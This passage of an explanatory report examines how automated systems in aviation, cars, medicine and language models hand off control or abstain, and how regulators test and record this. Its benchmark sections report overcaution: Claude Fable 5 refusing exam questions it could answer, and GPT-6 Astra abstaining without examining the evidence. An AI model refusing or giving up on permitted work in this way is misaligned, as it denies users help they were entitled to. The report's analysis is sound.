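| 2A | Cooperates with the user and can act automatically | Directs and oversees, and can override at any time |
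| 2B | Collaborates with the user and can act automatically | Oversees, and can override at any time |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Acts as a safeguard, monitoring remotely |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | Has no part in the operation |

At Level 2, the concept paper relies on override by the user, who "consistently remains accountable for the operations". Hand-off becomes more important at Level 3A, where a remote supervisor is less likely to be following every action. EASA's guidance first covered that level in June 2026, when the agency released a third version of the concept paper for comment. According to EASA (2026), the new version also covers operations where the user isn't present. The consultation closed on 12 August.

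Aviation engineers give each software or hardware item an assurance level from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Under its 2024 concept paper, EASA will initially accept machine learning trained on labelled examples only in items at level C or below. For models that learn without labels, it will accept only level D. This restriction removes much of the need for a hand-off rule, because it keeps these models out of functions where a missed hand-off would be most dangerous.

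### Testing the whole operational domain

An aircraft system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed to work in. For a camera that recognises runways, these might include visibility, the angle of the sun and the state of the runway surface. The system can't reliably hand control back to pilots at the limits of this domain unless its makers know those limits and have tested the system within them.

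EASA's concept paper proposes that applicants evaluate a trained model's performance across all pairs of these conditions. Ten conditions with five ranges each, for example, would make 45 pairs with 25 combinations each, or 1,125 combinations in total. One test flight or simulated image covers 45 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen cases could cover all 1,125. Testing every combination of all ten conditions would take 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, cases.

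Testing pairs is therefore practical, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a low sun, a wet runway and light fog. The concept paper calls for coverage of the whole domain when assessing a model's stability, meaning that small changes in the input don't cause large changes in the output. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA suggests dividing the domain into many small blocks and checking each for data and stability. It describes producing evidence of completeness as "a significant engineering hurdle" once the number of conditions grows.

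The concept paper also covers models that move to a new setting. If a company has approval for a function at one airport and wants to use it at another, it has to review the boundaries of the domain, collect data for what has changed and repeat the checks on whether testing was complete. A company that buys a ready-made model has to identify and deactivate the functions it doesn't need.

### What NPA 2025-07 would require

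Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which EASA published on 10 November 2025, would turn this approach into regulatory requirements. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and the public had three months to comment, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025).

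*Navigating the Runway*, from Halldale's training magazine, reports the main duties as EASA explained them. Organisations would have to define an operational domain for each AI system and show that their training, validation and test data represent it. Once the system is in service, they would have to track measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep records that investigators can use. The system could not keep learning while in operation. Developers would train new versions offline and introduce them through a controlled change process, so a model couldn't drift from the version the authority had assessed.

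EASA told Halldale that operators must understand the system's limitations and be able to "safely intervene when necessary". 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a drone-training site, adds that the system must explain its outputs to users, support shared awareness of the situation and help manage errors. The summary also reports that the proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic.

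The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that an AI system may stop giving answers when it reaches the limits of its domain, or may invent a solution without telling the user. If it invents a solution, it has failed to hand off, and monitoring or better training might reveal this. If it stops answering, it has abstained, perhaps correctly, but it may do so when the pilot's workload is highest and leave the pilot with a problem the system had been handling. A duty to let the pilot intervene covers only override, so it doesn't directly address either failure.

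EASA recognises the difficulty in its conference paper, which states that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations. That question would have suited the MCAS assessment well, but it is only a suggestion, and the paper sets no test or pass mark for it.

The specifications are not yet in force. EASA told Halldale that it planned a second proposal in 2026 to connect them to existing aviation regulations, but as of December 2026 it does not appear to have issued one. In September the agency was still describing NPA 2025-07 as a proposal. The higher levels may not matter in practice for some time. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035.

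### A joint standard on machine learning

Companies will also need an accepted engineering process for showing that they meet such requirements. SAE International and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write one. The document, ARP6983/ED-324, covers the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning.

EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August to mid-September 2025. In September, the committee told an FAA meeting that it aimed to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). It isn't clear whether it met that date. EUROCAE has listed a companion report with supporting information for June 2027, along with another on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Early applicants may therefore have to work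 without some of the explanatory material. After publication, EASA and the FAA would still each have to accept the standard before it became an official route to approval.

### Handing over to another machine first

Air France 447 shows the danger of handing a pilot a difficult aircraft without warning. One alternative, commonly called *run-time assurance*, is to hand control to a simpler automated system first. ASTM International, a standards organisation, describes this design in its practice F3269, which it wrote for drones and later extended to other aircraft.

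In this design, a complex function, such as a neural network, normally controls the aircraft while a monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to break a safety limit. If it is, a switch transfers control to a backup function that is simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. The backup might climb, level the wings or hold position. Engineers then only have to prove that the monitor, switch and backup will intervene in time, not that the neural network is always right.

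The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit. Suppose a drone flies towards a no-fly boundary at 20 metres per second. The monitor and switch need half a second to respond, and the backup can brake at 4 metres per second squared. The drone covers 10 metres before it starts to brake and another 50 while stopping, so the switch must happen at least 60 metres from the boundary. If the position could be wrong by 5 metres, the distance becomes 65 metres. A much larger margin will cause needless hand-offs whenever the drone does legitimate work near the boundary.

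Monitoring works best for limits that a simple program can calculate, such as distance from the ground. It is harder to monitor whether a neural network has identified the correct runway, because checking that may take a second recognition system as complex as the first. A monitor also needs reliable inputs. On the 737 MAX, a monitor that relied on the same faulty sensor as the main function would have accepted the same false reading.

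*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) examines a related approach for ACAS X, a family of systems for avoiding mid-air collisions. It cites a review of certification methods that found no single method sufficient at every level of criticality. Run-time monitoring, formal verification (which uses mathematical proof) and restrictions on the system's architecture each met only some of the objectives. EASA's concept paper leaves room for combining these methods, since it accepts that developers may not be able to explain a model fully and may have to reduce the remaining risk by other means.

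A backup function also usually can't finish the flight. A drone that stops short of a boundary and hovers is safe only while its battery lasts, so a person may still have to choose where it lands. The operator has more time to decide than the Air France crew had, provided the system alerts them that the backup has taken over.

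## How hand-offs are tested before approval and counted in use

An ordinary accuracy test shows little about hand-offs, because few ordinary cases call for one. Suppose a car should request human help on one trip in 1,000, and testers take it on 10,000 trips. About ten of those trips will call for a hand-off. A car that missed all ten would still have handled 99.9% of its trips correctly. Testers therefore have to create these situations, for example by covering a camera, hiding the lane markings or giving a retinal screening program blurred photographs.

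### Missed and needless hand-offs

Testers also need two separate figures. The missed hand-off rate is the share of cases needing a hand-off in which the system carried on. The needless hand-off rate is the share of cases the system would have handled correctly that it handed off anyway. The table gives invented results for a very cautious system on 1,000 test cases.

| | Hand-off needed | Hand-off not needed |
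|---|---|---|
| System hands off | 49 | 570 |
| System carries on | 1 | 380 |

The system misses 1 of the 50 hand-offs it should make (2%) and needlessly hands off 570 of the 950 cases it could have handled (60%). A less cautious system might miss 5 of the 50 (10%) and make 38 needless hand-offs (4%). The cautious system has a lower selective risk, which is the error rate on the cases a system keeps, at 1 ÷ 381 or 0.3%, against 5 ÷ 917 or 0.5%. But it sends people 619 cases, of which only 8% need a person, while the less cautious system sends 83, of which 54% do. People who get that many false alarms are likely to take later hand-offs less seriously.

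A system that handed off every case would pass a test containing only situations that call for a hand-off, so the test has to include ordinary cases too. The checklist in UN Regulation No. 157 covers whether a car issues a transition demand when it should, but sets no limit on how often it may issue unnecessary demands.

Needless hand-offs can be dangerous. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car in California switched off its automated driving because a diagnostic check could mistake a harmless rounding error for a location fault. The car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

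To identify a needless hand-off, testers must work out what the system would have done if it had continued. With medical software, they can run the diagnostic model on the images the quality check rejected. This also helps correct accuracy figures that leave out patients with no result. With a car, they can replay the recorded sensor data in a simulator, but the other drivers in the recording can't react to anything the car does differently.

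### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a system misses a hand-off with probability *p* each time one is needed, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When *n* is large, this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

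| Trials with no missed hand-off | 95% upper bound on the missed hand-off rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A system that misses a quarter of its hand-offs could therefore still pass ten test runs in a row. To show that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 events that should trigger a hand-off, with no misses. With one miss, the tester needs about 4,700.

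A system also has to be much better than the target to pass reliably. If its true miss rate is 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a miss. At 1 in 30,000, the chance is about 90%.

These are counts of triggering events, not of hours or miles. If a car meets such an event once every 100 hours, 3,000 events take 300,000 hours of driving. Approval tests are much smaller. Under the original version of UN Regulation No. 157, the authority must simulate a fault in at least one unit of the system and may not test several faults at once. The debate over what counts as "sufficient" fallback testing for driverless cars is partly about whether anyone should have to justify such numbers.

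The 3/*n* rule assumes independent trials, but repeated tests often aren't independent. If engineers run the same software 3,000 times on the same stretch of faded lane markings, they learn little more than from a few runs. The bound also applies only to the mix of events in the test, so 3,000 successful hand-offs in rain provide almost no evidence about roadworks. When a person has to take over, testers also need to include a range of people and allow for the fact that participants expect something to happen. Aviation testers account for this expectation by delaying the pilot's response.

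### What simulation adds

Engineers can use simulation to produce thousands of triggering events without hurting anyone. For example, they can drop a load from a virtual lorry at different speeds and in different light. The UN rules on automated driving that countries adopted in June call for credible simulation alongside track and road tests, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*.

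A simulated result applies to real roads only if the virtual sensors fail in the same ways as real ones and the simulated events include the kinds that real cars meet. Suppose the simulator leaves out 2% of the situations that call for a hand-off, and the car misses half of those. Its real missed hand-off rate is then at least 1%. A million simulated runs with no missed hand-offs would give an upper bound of 0.0003%, which is correct for the simulator, but the real rate would be more than 3,000 times higher.

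Testers can partly check a simulator's accuracy by running the same scenarios on a track and comparing the results. The comparison can reveal a poor model of rain on a camera lens, but not a kind of event that nobody thought to include in either test.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Novel inputs are the hardest part of testing a hand-off, because the tester has to choose examples without knowing what will turn up in use.

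In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Yucen Lily Li, Daohan Lu and colleagues examined common methods that try to detect unfamiliar inputs from the workings of an ordinary classifier. In their example, a model trained to tell cats from dogs learns the features that separate the two animals, rather than what cats and dogs look like in general. If a photograph of an aeroplane contains some of those features, the model may confidently label it a cat.

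One family of methods flags an input when the model is uncertain. This confuses novelty with ambiguity, so it may reject an ordinary photograph of an odd-looking dog and accept one of an aeroplane. Another family measures how far the input lies from the training examples in the model's internal representation, but nothing in training required that representation to set aeroplanes apart. Li and colleagues argue that larger models and more data do not remove this mismatch between what the methods measure and whether an input is unfamiliar. Such detectors can still be useful when unfamiliar inputs happen to produce high uncertainty or lie far from the training examples, but a good score on one set of unfamiliar images is weak evidence of how a detector will perform on the next.

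This changes how to count trials. If a tester shows a system 300 images of each of ten unfamiliar kinds of object and it rejects all 3,000, the sample size for predicting how it will treat an eleventh kind is closer to ten than to 3,000. The upper bound on the rate at which it fails to reject images of a new kind is therefore closer to 26% than to 0.1%.

Developers can also train on the inputs in a published test until those inputs are no longer unfamiliar. NHTSA intends to identify tests for automated driving that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable", according to the Office of Management and Budget's list of planned US rules. Those qualities suit a braking test, but to test how a system handles unfamiliar inputs, the regulator would also have to keep some of the test material secret and replace it regularly.

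### What the records in use can reveal

No test before approval can cover every trigger for a hand-off, so regulators also depend on records from use. Most existing record-keeping systems were designed to capture harm or malfunctions, and they only sometimes record missed hand-offs.

| Record | What gets an event into it | Is a missed hand-off visible? |
|---|---|---|
| Car data recorder, Regulation No. 157 | Transition demands, overrides, stops, collisions | Only by inference |
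| California disengagement reports, now dropped | A detected failure, or a test driver's takeover for safety | Often, but mixed with successful hand-offs |
| California's new reports | System failures, stranded cars, hard braking | Sometimes |
| US federal crash reports | A crash during use or within 30 seconds afterwards | Only after a crash |
| FDA adverse-event reports | Death, serious injury or certain malfunctions | Only if someone connects the harm to the device |
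| AI Act serious-incident reports | Death, serious harm or a breach of fundamental rights, among others | Only if someone connects the harm to the system |

Regulation No. 157 requires the most detailed record of hand-offs. In the original version, the car's recorder must log every transition demand and its cause, such as a planned event, an unplanned event, a system failure or an unavailable driver. It must also log how the driver switched the system off, when a minimum risk manoeuvre began, and any detected collision. Each entry's timestamp is accurate to within one second. An investigator can therefore estimate how long a driver took to respond, but an error of up to a second in both the start and end times is large when typical responses take about three seconds.

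The recorder has no entry for a missed hand-off, because the car never issued a demand for the driver to take over. An investigator has to look for an override or a collision with no demand before it. An override is ambiguous, because the driver may have seen a danger the car missed or just wanted to change lanes. The recorder is also no substitute for a national count, because the regulation leaves data access to national and regional law.

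GlobalAutoRegs summarises recommendations that recorders in newer automated driving systems also log each time the car leaves its operational design domain. An exit with no fallback response after it is strong evidence of a missed hand-off. But the car can log an exit only if it detects one. If fog takes the car outside its domain and the car doesn't detect this, the recorder will show neither the exit nor the missing response.

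### California drops disengagement reports

For more than a decade, California came closest to a public count of hand-offs. From 2014, its rules required companies testing automated cars to report "disengagements" each year. The last reports covered more than nine million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles notice *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026).

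A disengagement was a switch-off either because the technology had detected a failure or because safety required the test driver to take over. In the first case, at least the trigger for the hand-off worked. The second is often a missed hand-off that a person caught in time. The combined count is hard to interpret because if engineers improve a car's ability to detect its own limits, the first kind may rise while the second falls, and the total could rise or fall.

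The total also depended on where a company tested and how readily its drivers intervened. A company could lower it by choosing easier roads or by telling drivers to wait longer before taking the wheel, though waiting longer would make testing more dangerous. The California DMV says the reports are not designed for comparing companies. They also left out driving under a deployment permit, the kind needed for commercial service, so as Waymo's taxi business grew, they omitted the driving that mattered most to the public.

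On 28 April 2026 California adopted the rules described in its DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), and it is phasing some of them in. The rules replace disengagement reports with figures for system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles driven. All except the braking figures will cover commercial service as well as testing, according to the California State Assembly. Anyone can use the mileage figures to calculate how often these events occur per mile.

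A driverless car is immobilised when it stops in a live traffic lane and can't continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. The company must report how many minutes the car was stopped, what it tried before a person took over, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars were stuck at once. These reports are good evidence about the fallback, but they may not capture a car that waits ten minutes for remote advice and then drives on by itself, which many Waymo cars apparently did in the San Francisco power cut.

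The new rules may make missed hand-offs during testing harder to see. They require companies to report when a test driver takes over in response to a system failure, which the rules define as a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. A driver might grab the wheel because a car that is otherwise working normally misreads a row of cones. The old definition counted this as a disengagement, but the company could now argue that it doesn't have to report the takeover because nothing malfunctioned.

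Waymo's recent trouble on Californian freeways is one such case. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that three of its driverless cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame in November. The DMV barred the company from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective action. According to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026), Waymo then suspended freeway driving throughout the US. It had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas.

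The cars kept driving where they should have stopped, turned away or asked for help. A car that drives through a closure isn't immobilised and may not brake hard, so counts of those events could miss it. Under one of the new rules, though, a police officer who sees an automated car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance, even if the car never detected that it should have handed off. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the car's driving as a clear danger.

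### US federal crash reports

NHTSA has collected crash reports on automated driving since 2021 under a standing order. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and covers both Level 2 assistance and Levels 3 to 5. Companies must report a crash within five days if someone is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user is hit, or an airbag goes off. For Levels 3 to 5, they must also report crashes that leave a vehicle needing a tow, and some minor crashes. For Level 2 cars, the amended order no longer requires reports of crashes whose only serious consequence was a tow, as noted in Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*.

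A crash counts if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a crash must still be reported if the system switched off just before impact. A crash like Pony.ai's falls well inside this window. NHTSA defends the 30 seconds in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) as an allowance for hand-off time and for drivers' confusion about which mode the car is in. The window may still be slightly short, because drivers in Merat and colleagues' simulator study needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering.

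The report form has a field for whether the car was inside its operational design domain. If the answer is "no" and the system was still driving, that suggests a missed hand-off. But companies can claim confidentiality for this answer, the written account of the crash and the software version. NHTSA still sees all three, while outside researchers may not see the first two, which are the most likely to reveal what went wrong.

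The order applies only when a company has "notice" of a crash. Consumer Reports points to two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later and of the other from federal investigators after a month, although it was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system. Consumer Reports wants companies that can monitor their vehicles to be required to find such crashes. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, saying it already covers information from any source and in any form, but this doesn't address information that a company could collect but doesn't.

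Consumer Reports has proposed adding requests to intervene and miles driven to these reports. The first would distinguish crashes in which the car issued no request from those in which it did and the driver failed to take over. The second would allow crash rates to be calculated. Forty crashes in 2 million miles is ten times the rate of forty in 20 million, but the current reports alone can't show that difference.

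NHTSA turned down similar requests in May 2026, when it sought approval to continue the programme for three more years. It described the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies, and said it could ask for mileage during an investigation. It also declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra burden. Waymo's entries into construction zones count as crashes only if somebody or something is hit, so the federal system could miss a whole series of them. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would reopen these questions.

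Combining crashes, requests and miles would still leave out missed hand-offs that caused no harm. To estimate those, a regulator could have reviewers examine a random sample of ordinary driving. If they found 6 missed hand-offs in 2,000 hours, the estimated rate would be 3 per 1,000 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 6.5.

### Medical devices and the AI Act

The FDA's adverse event rules require a manufacturer to report, normally within 30 days, when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again. Hospitals have their own reporting duties, but doctors' offices don't, including the primary care offices where a retinal screening program like IDx-DR is meant to be used.

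Suppose such a program accepts a photograph it should have rejected and reports no disease. Two years later, an eye specialist finds advanced damage. For a report to reach the FDA, somebody has to remember the old test, suspect the software and tell the manufacturer. The manufacturer might reply that a device with a stated sensitivity of 87% will miss some patients even when it works as intended. A needless abstention is even less likely to be reported, because a patient who gets no result has no obvious injury. The FDA also warns against calculating rates from these reports, since nobody knows how many events go unreported or how often people use each device.

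Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days and sooner in the most severe cases. The Act defines a serious incident more broadly than the FDA does. Besides death and serious harm to health, it includes serious harm to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If a CV-sorting program rejects applicants with foreign qualifications when it should have passed them to a recruiter, that could be reportable discrimination. The applicants would probably never learn why they were rejected, so the employer or the provider would have to find the pattern.

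Article 73 adds less for products that have their own safety laws. For medical devices, it covers only breaches of fundamental rights, while device law covers injuries. It doesn't apply to cars or aircraft.

The Act's rules on record-keeping may be more useful for this purpose. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, including those that help to identify risks. For remote biometric identification, the log must identify the people who checked each match, so an authority can see whether the two-person review took place. The Act doesn't explicitly require other systems to log deferrals. The provider of the CV program could satisfy Article 12 with a record of when the program ran and what it decided, but not which applications it assessed for possible referral to a recruiter.

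## When general-purpose models abstain or ask for help

Because a retinal screening program has one task, its maker can list most of the conditions in which it should return no result. A chatbot can receive questions about anything from people its developer knows nothing about, so researchers study its limits with large sets of test questions, some of which have no good answer. Some developers also publish data on how often agents, which are models that use tools to take actions such as running code, stop to ask for help.

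### Four ways of holding back

People often use "refusal" for several behaviours that have different triggers.

| Behaviour | Example | Trigger | If the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying "I don't know" | A user asks for an obscure person's birthday | The model lacks the information | The question stays unanswered |
| Refusing a harmful request | A user asks for help making a weapon | A safety rule | The user gets no help |
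| Asking the user to clarify | A user asks how much of a drug to give a dog, without stating its weight | The request lacks a detail | The task waits |
| Pausing for approval | A coding agent is about to delete files | The action is risky | The action waits |

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes "epistemic abstention", where a model recognises a gap in its capability, from "prescriptive refusal", where it follows a safety policy. A model may refuse to give instructions for a weapon even if it could give them perfectly, so such refusals don't show that it can detect its own limits.

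Mixing the two can badly distort a test. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model released earlier in 2026, has safeguards that block some scientific questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI passed whatever Fable 5 refused to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, rather than to a person. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the pair scored 93%. With refusals counted as failures, the score was 56%, so Opus 4.8 must have correctly answered refused questions that made up about 38% of the test. Since these were exam questions, most of the refusals were probably needless.

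Clarification and approval are both forms of deferral, but they require different things of the user. When a model asks for the dog's weight, the user supplies a fact and the model finishes the task. A user who is asked to approve a deletion is what Baum and Laux call a gate, and has to judge whether the agent is right.

### Why guessing pays

Language models first learn by predicting text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this stage produces false statements even if every training document is true. Unlike spelling, people's birthdays follow no pattern that a model can learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

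Developers can reduce such errors with further training that teaches a model to say "I don't know". But most of the tests they use to compare models discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and none for a wrong or missing one. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so a model scores highest by always guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

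Taking points away for wrong answers changes this. Let a wrong answer cost *L* points, an abstention score 0, and *p* be the probability that the model's answer is right. Answering is worth *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero when

*p* > *L* ÷ (1 + *L*)

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Answering pays when confidence is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

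This is Chow's rule, with the examiner setting the cost of deferral. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, so the model can adjust to it as a student would.

Their later article in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), shows how current scoring can penalize a safety improvement. The researchers gave 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025. In one condition, each model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% of questions to about 9%, while right answers fell from 71% to 61%. On a leaderboard that counts only right answers, the safer version scores ten points lower. If each error also loses a point, its score rises from 0.43 to 0.52.

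When the researchers stated the penalty for an error, the models abstained more as it rose, but still too rarely. At penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher.

Smaller models may not respond to the stated confidence threshold at all. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on questions that came with a minimum confidence for answering. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, some models declined a question at a low threshold but answered it at a higher one, which a model following the rule would not do.

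A developer could therefore point to a high abstention rate even if the model is only reacting to the wording of its instructions. Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model, by comparing the threshold with a separate confidence score. This guarantees that raising the threshold never increases coverage. But the score needs calibrating on questions with known answers, and a calibration from one set of questions worked less well on another.

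### From AbstentionBench to the models of 2026

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some are too vague. The researchers made others by deleting necessary information from maths and science problems. The paper's main measure is the share of these questions on which a model abstains, which is 100% minus the missed hand-off rate.

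Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Two open models given extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it, and often invented the missing information. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but often don't say so when it isn't. In AbstentionBench, instructions describing when to abstain helped without causing many more needless abstentions.

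Those results are only a starting point, since the models included GPT-4o and o1, which are now well out of date. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) tested 14 models, some of them recent, on 3,000 questions in August 2026. The questions were about invented things, events after the models' training, very obscure facts, and documents from which the researchers had removed the answer.

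The models abstained in 96.6% of cases when the answer was missing from the documents, and answered correctly in 99.2% when the researchers restored it. This is close to what a company needs from a chatbot that answers only from the company's manuals, even though the panel included some old and small models.

Results across all 3,000 questions varied much more between models. Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained or hedged on 86% of them, Claude 5 Sonnet on 74% and GPT-5.4-mini on 28%. GPT-5.4-mini gave an unqualified wrong answer to 63%, compared with 16% for Claude 5 Sonnet.

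The true gaps are probably smaller than these figures. The researchers used an automatic classifier to label the answers. In a sample that people also labelled, the classifier's estimate of how often models held back was 14 percentage points too low on average, and the error was smaller for Claude models than for the rest. Claude models still took the top four places under the human labels. The researchers also turned off step-by-step reasoning, so the tests don't show how these models behave with it on.

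Only the document questions came in matched pairs, with and without an answer. The other types had no such check for needless abstentions.

### The price of caution

Newer tests that include answerable questions suggest that some of the strongest models now abstain too readily. *FinCutBench* (2026) measures how up to date a model's financial knowledge is. It asked five models 1,800 multiple-choice questions about January to September 2026, three times each, first requiring a choice and then allowing "I don't know". The table restates the results as coverage and selective risk.

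| Model | Right when it had to choose | Coverage with "I don't know" allowed | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.8% | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7% | 12.6% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 37.5% | 15.4% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.6% | 17.1% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 38.0% | 36.3% | 47.8% |

On these recent questions, GPT-6 Astra was almost always right when it chose to answer, but it answered fewer than one in 25. When it had to choose an answer, it got more than half right. Whether it was too cautious depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If each wrong answer loses one point, it would average 0.08 points per question by always choosing an answer and 0.03 when allowed to say "I don't know". If each wrong answer loses three points, always choosing would average −0.85, far worse than when it can abstain.

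*EarthRecord* (2026) tests agents that use satellite images to answer questions about changes in land. Twelve of its questions can't be answered from the evidence available. Ten models each abstained in at least 30 of their 36 attempts at these questions, so most current models can detect when the evidence is insufficient. Gemini 3 Flash abstained in only five attempts.

The problem was abstention on questions that did have answers. GPT-6 Astra abstained in 39% of its attempts to identify what the images showed, and two related models had similar rates. They mostly gave up after two or three steps, without opening an image. GPT-6 Astra declined 25 of these questions every time, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly on all three attempts. This doesn't prove that GPT-6 Astra would have answered them correctly, but an agent has little basis for calling evidence insufficient if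 it hasn't looked at it.

On the questions that required a map, GPT-6 Astra gave about 41 right answers and 1 wrong one per 100 attempts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 abstained much less and gave about 69 right and 22 wrong. If a right answer earns one point, Sonnet 5.5 scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 1.3 points, and GPT-6 Astra scores higher when the penalty is larger. A student exploring a map might prefer Sonnet 5.5, while an official using the answer to fine a landowner should prefer GPT-6 Astra.

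Some rankings now account for this trade-off. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, deducts points for wrong guesses. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on its leaderboard, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon leads the overall index by 54 to 46. A developer that wants to top the index has a reason to train its model to abstain, though a single penalty can't suit both the student and the official.

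### Medical questions and referral

In medicine, withholding an answer is often not enough. Someone who describes crushing chest pain to a chatbot needs it to tell them to call an ambulance, not that it can't diagnose them. A clarifying question may be the right response to a question about a dog's medication dose, but it could waste time in an emergency.

In 2025 tests on MediQ, a set of medical questions in AbstentionBench, some models gave a definite answer almost every time they should have abstained. Newer models may do much better, but a higher score wouldn't show that they refer people properly, because Kirichenko and colleagues count any response that avoids a direct answer as an abstention. "I can't tell" and "go to hospital now" could earn the same credit.

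When IDx-DR returns no result, the patient is already at a clinic, which can arrange an appointment. A person using a chatbot at home has to recognise that the advice is urgent and act on it alone. A useful test would therefore check whether the chatbot recommends the right kind of help within the right timeframe, and ideally whether people follow the advice.

It would also need many harmless cases. Suppose 1,000 people ask about a headache and ten of them need urgent care. A chatbot that sends everyone to hospital misses no urgent cases but makes 990 needless referrals. One that ends every answer with "consult a doctor" gives the ten no way to tell that their cases are different.

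### How often agents stop, and how often people stop them

The most detailed public data on agents in real use come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Asking more on harder tasks is roughly the right behavior, and it didn't require anyone to write a list of triggers.

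From samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions, the company identified the most common reasons for each.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
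| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | They changed what they wanted | 5% |

Many of the interruptions in the top row may be missed hand-offs, because the user had to supply something the agent hadn't asked for. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may also stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Like California's old disengagement reports, the data show how often control passed to a person but not how often it should have.

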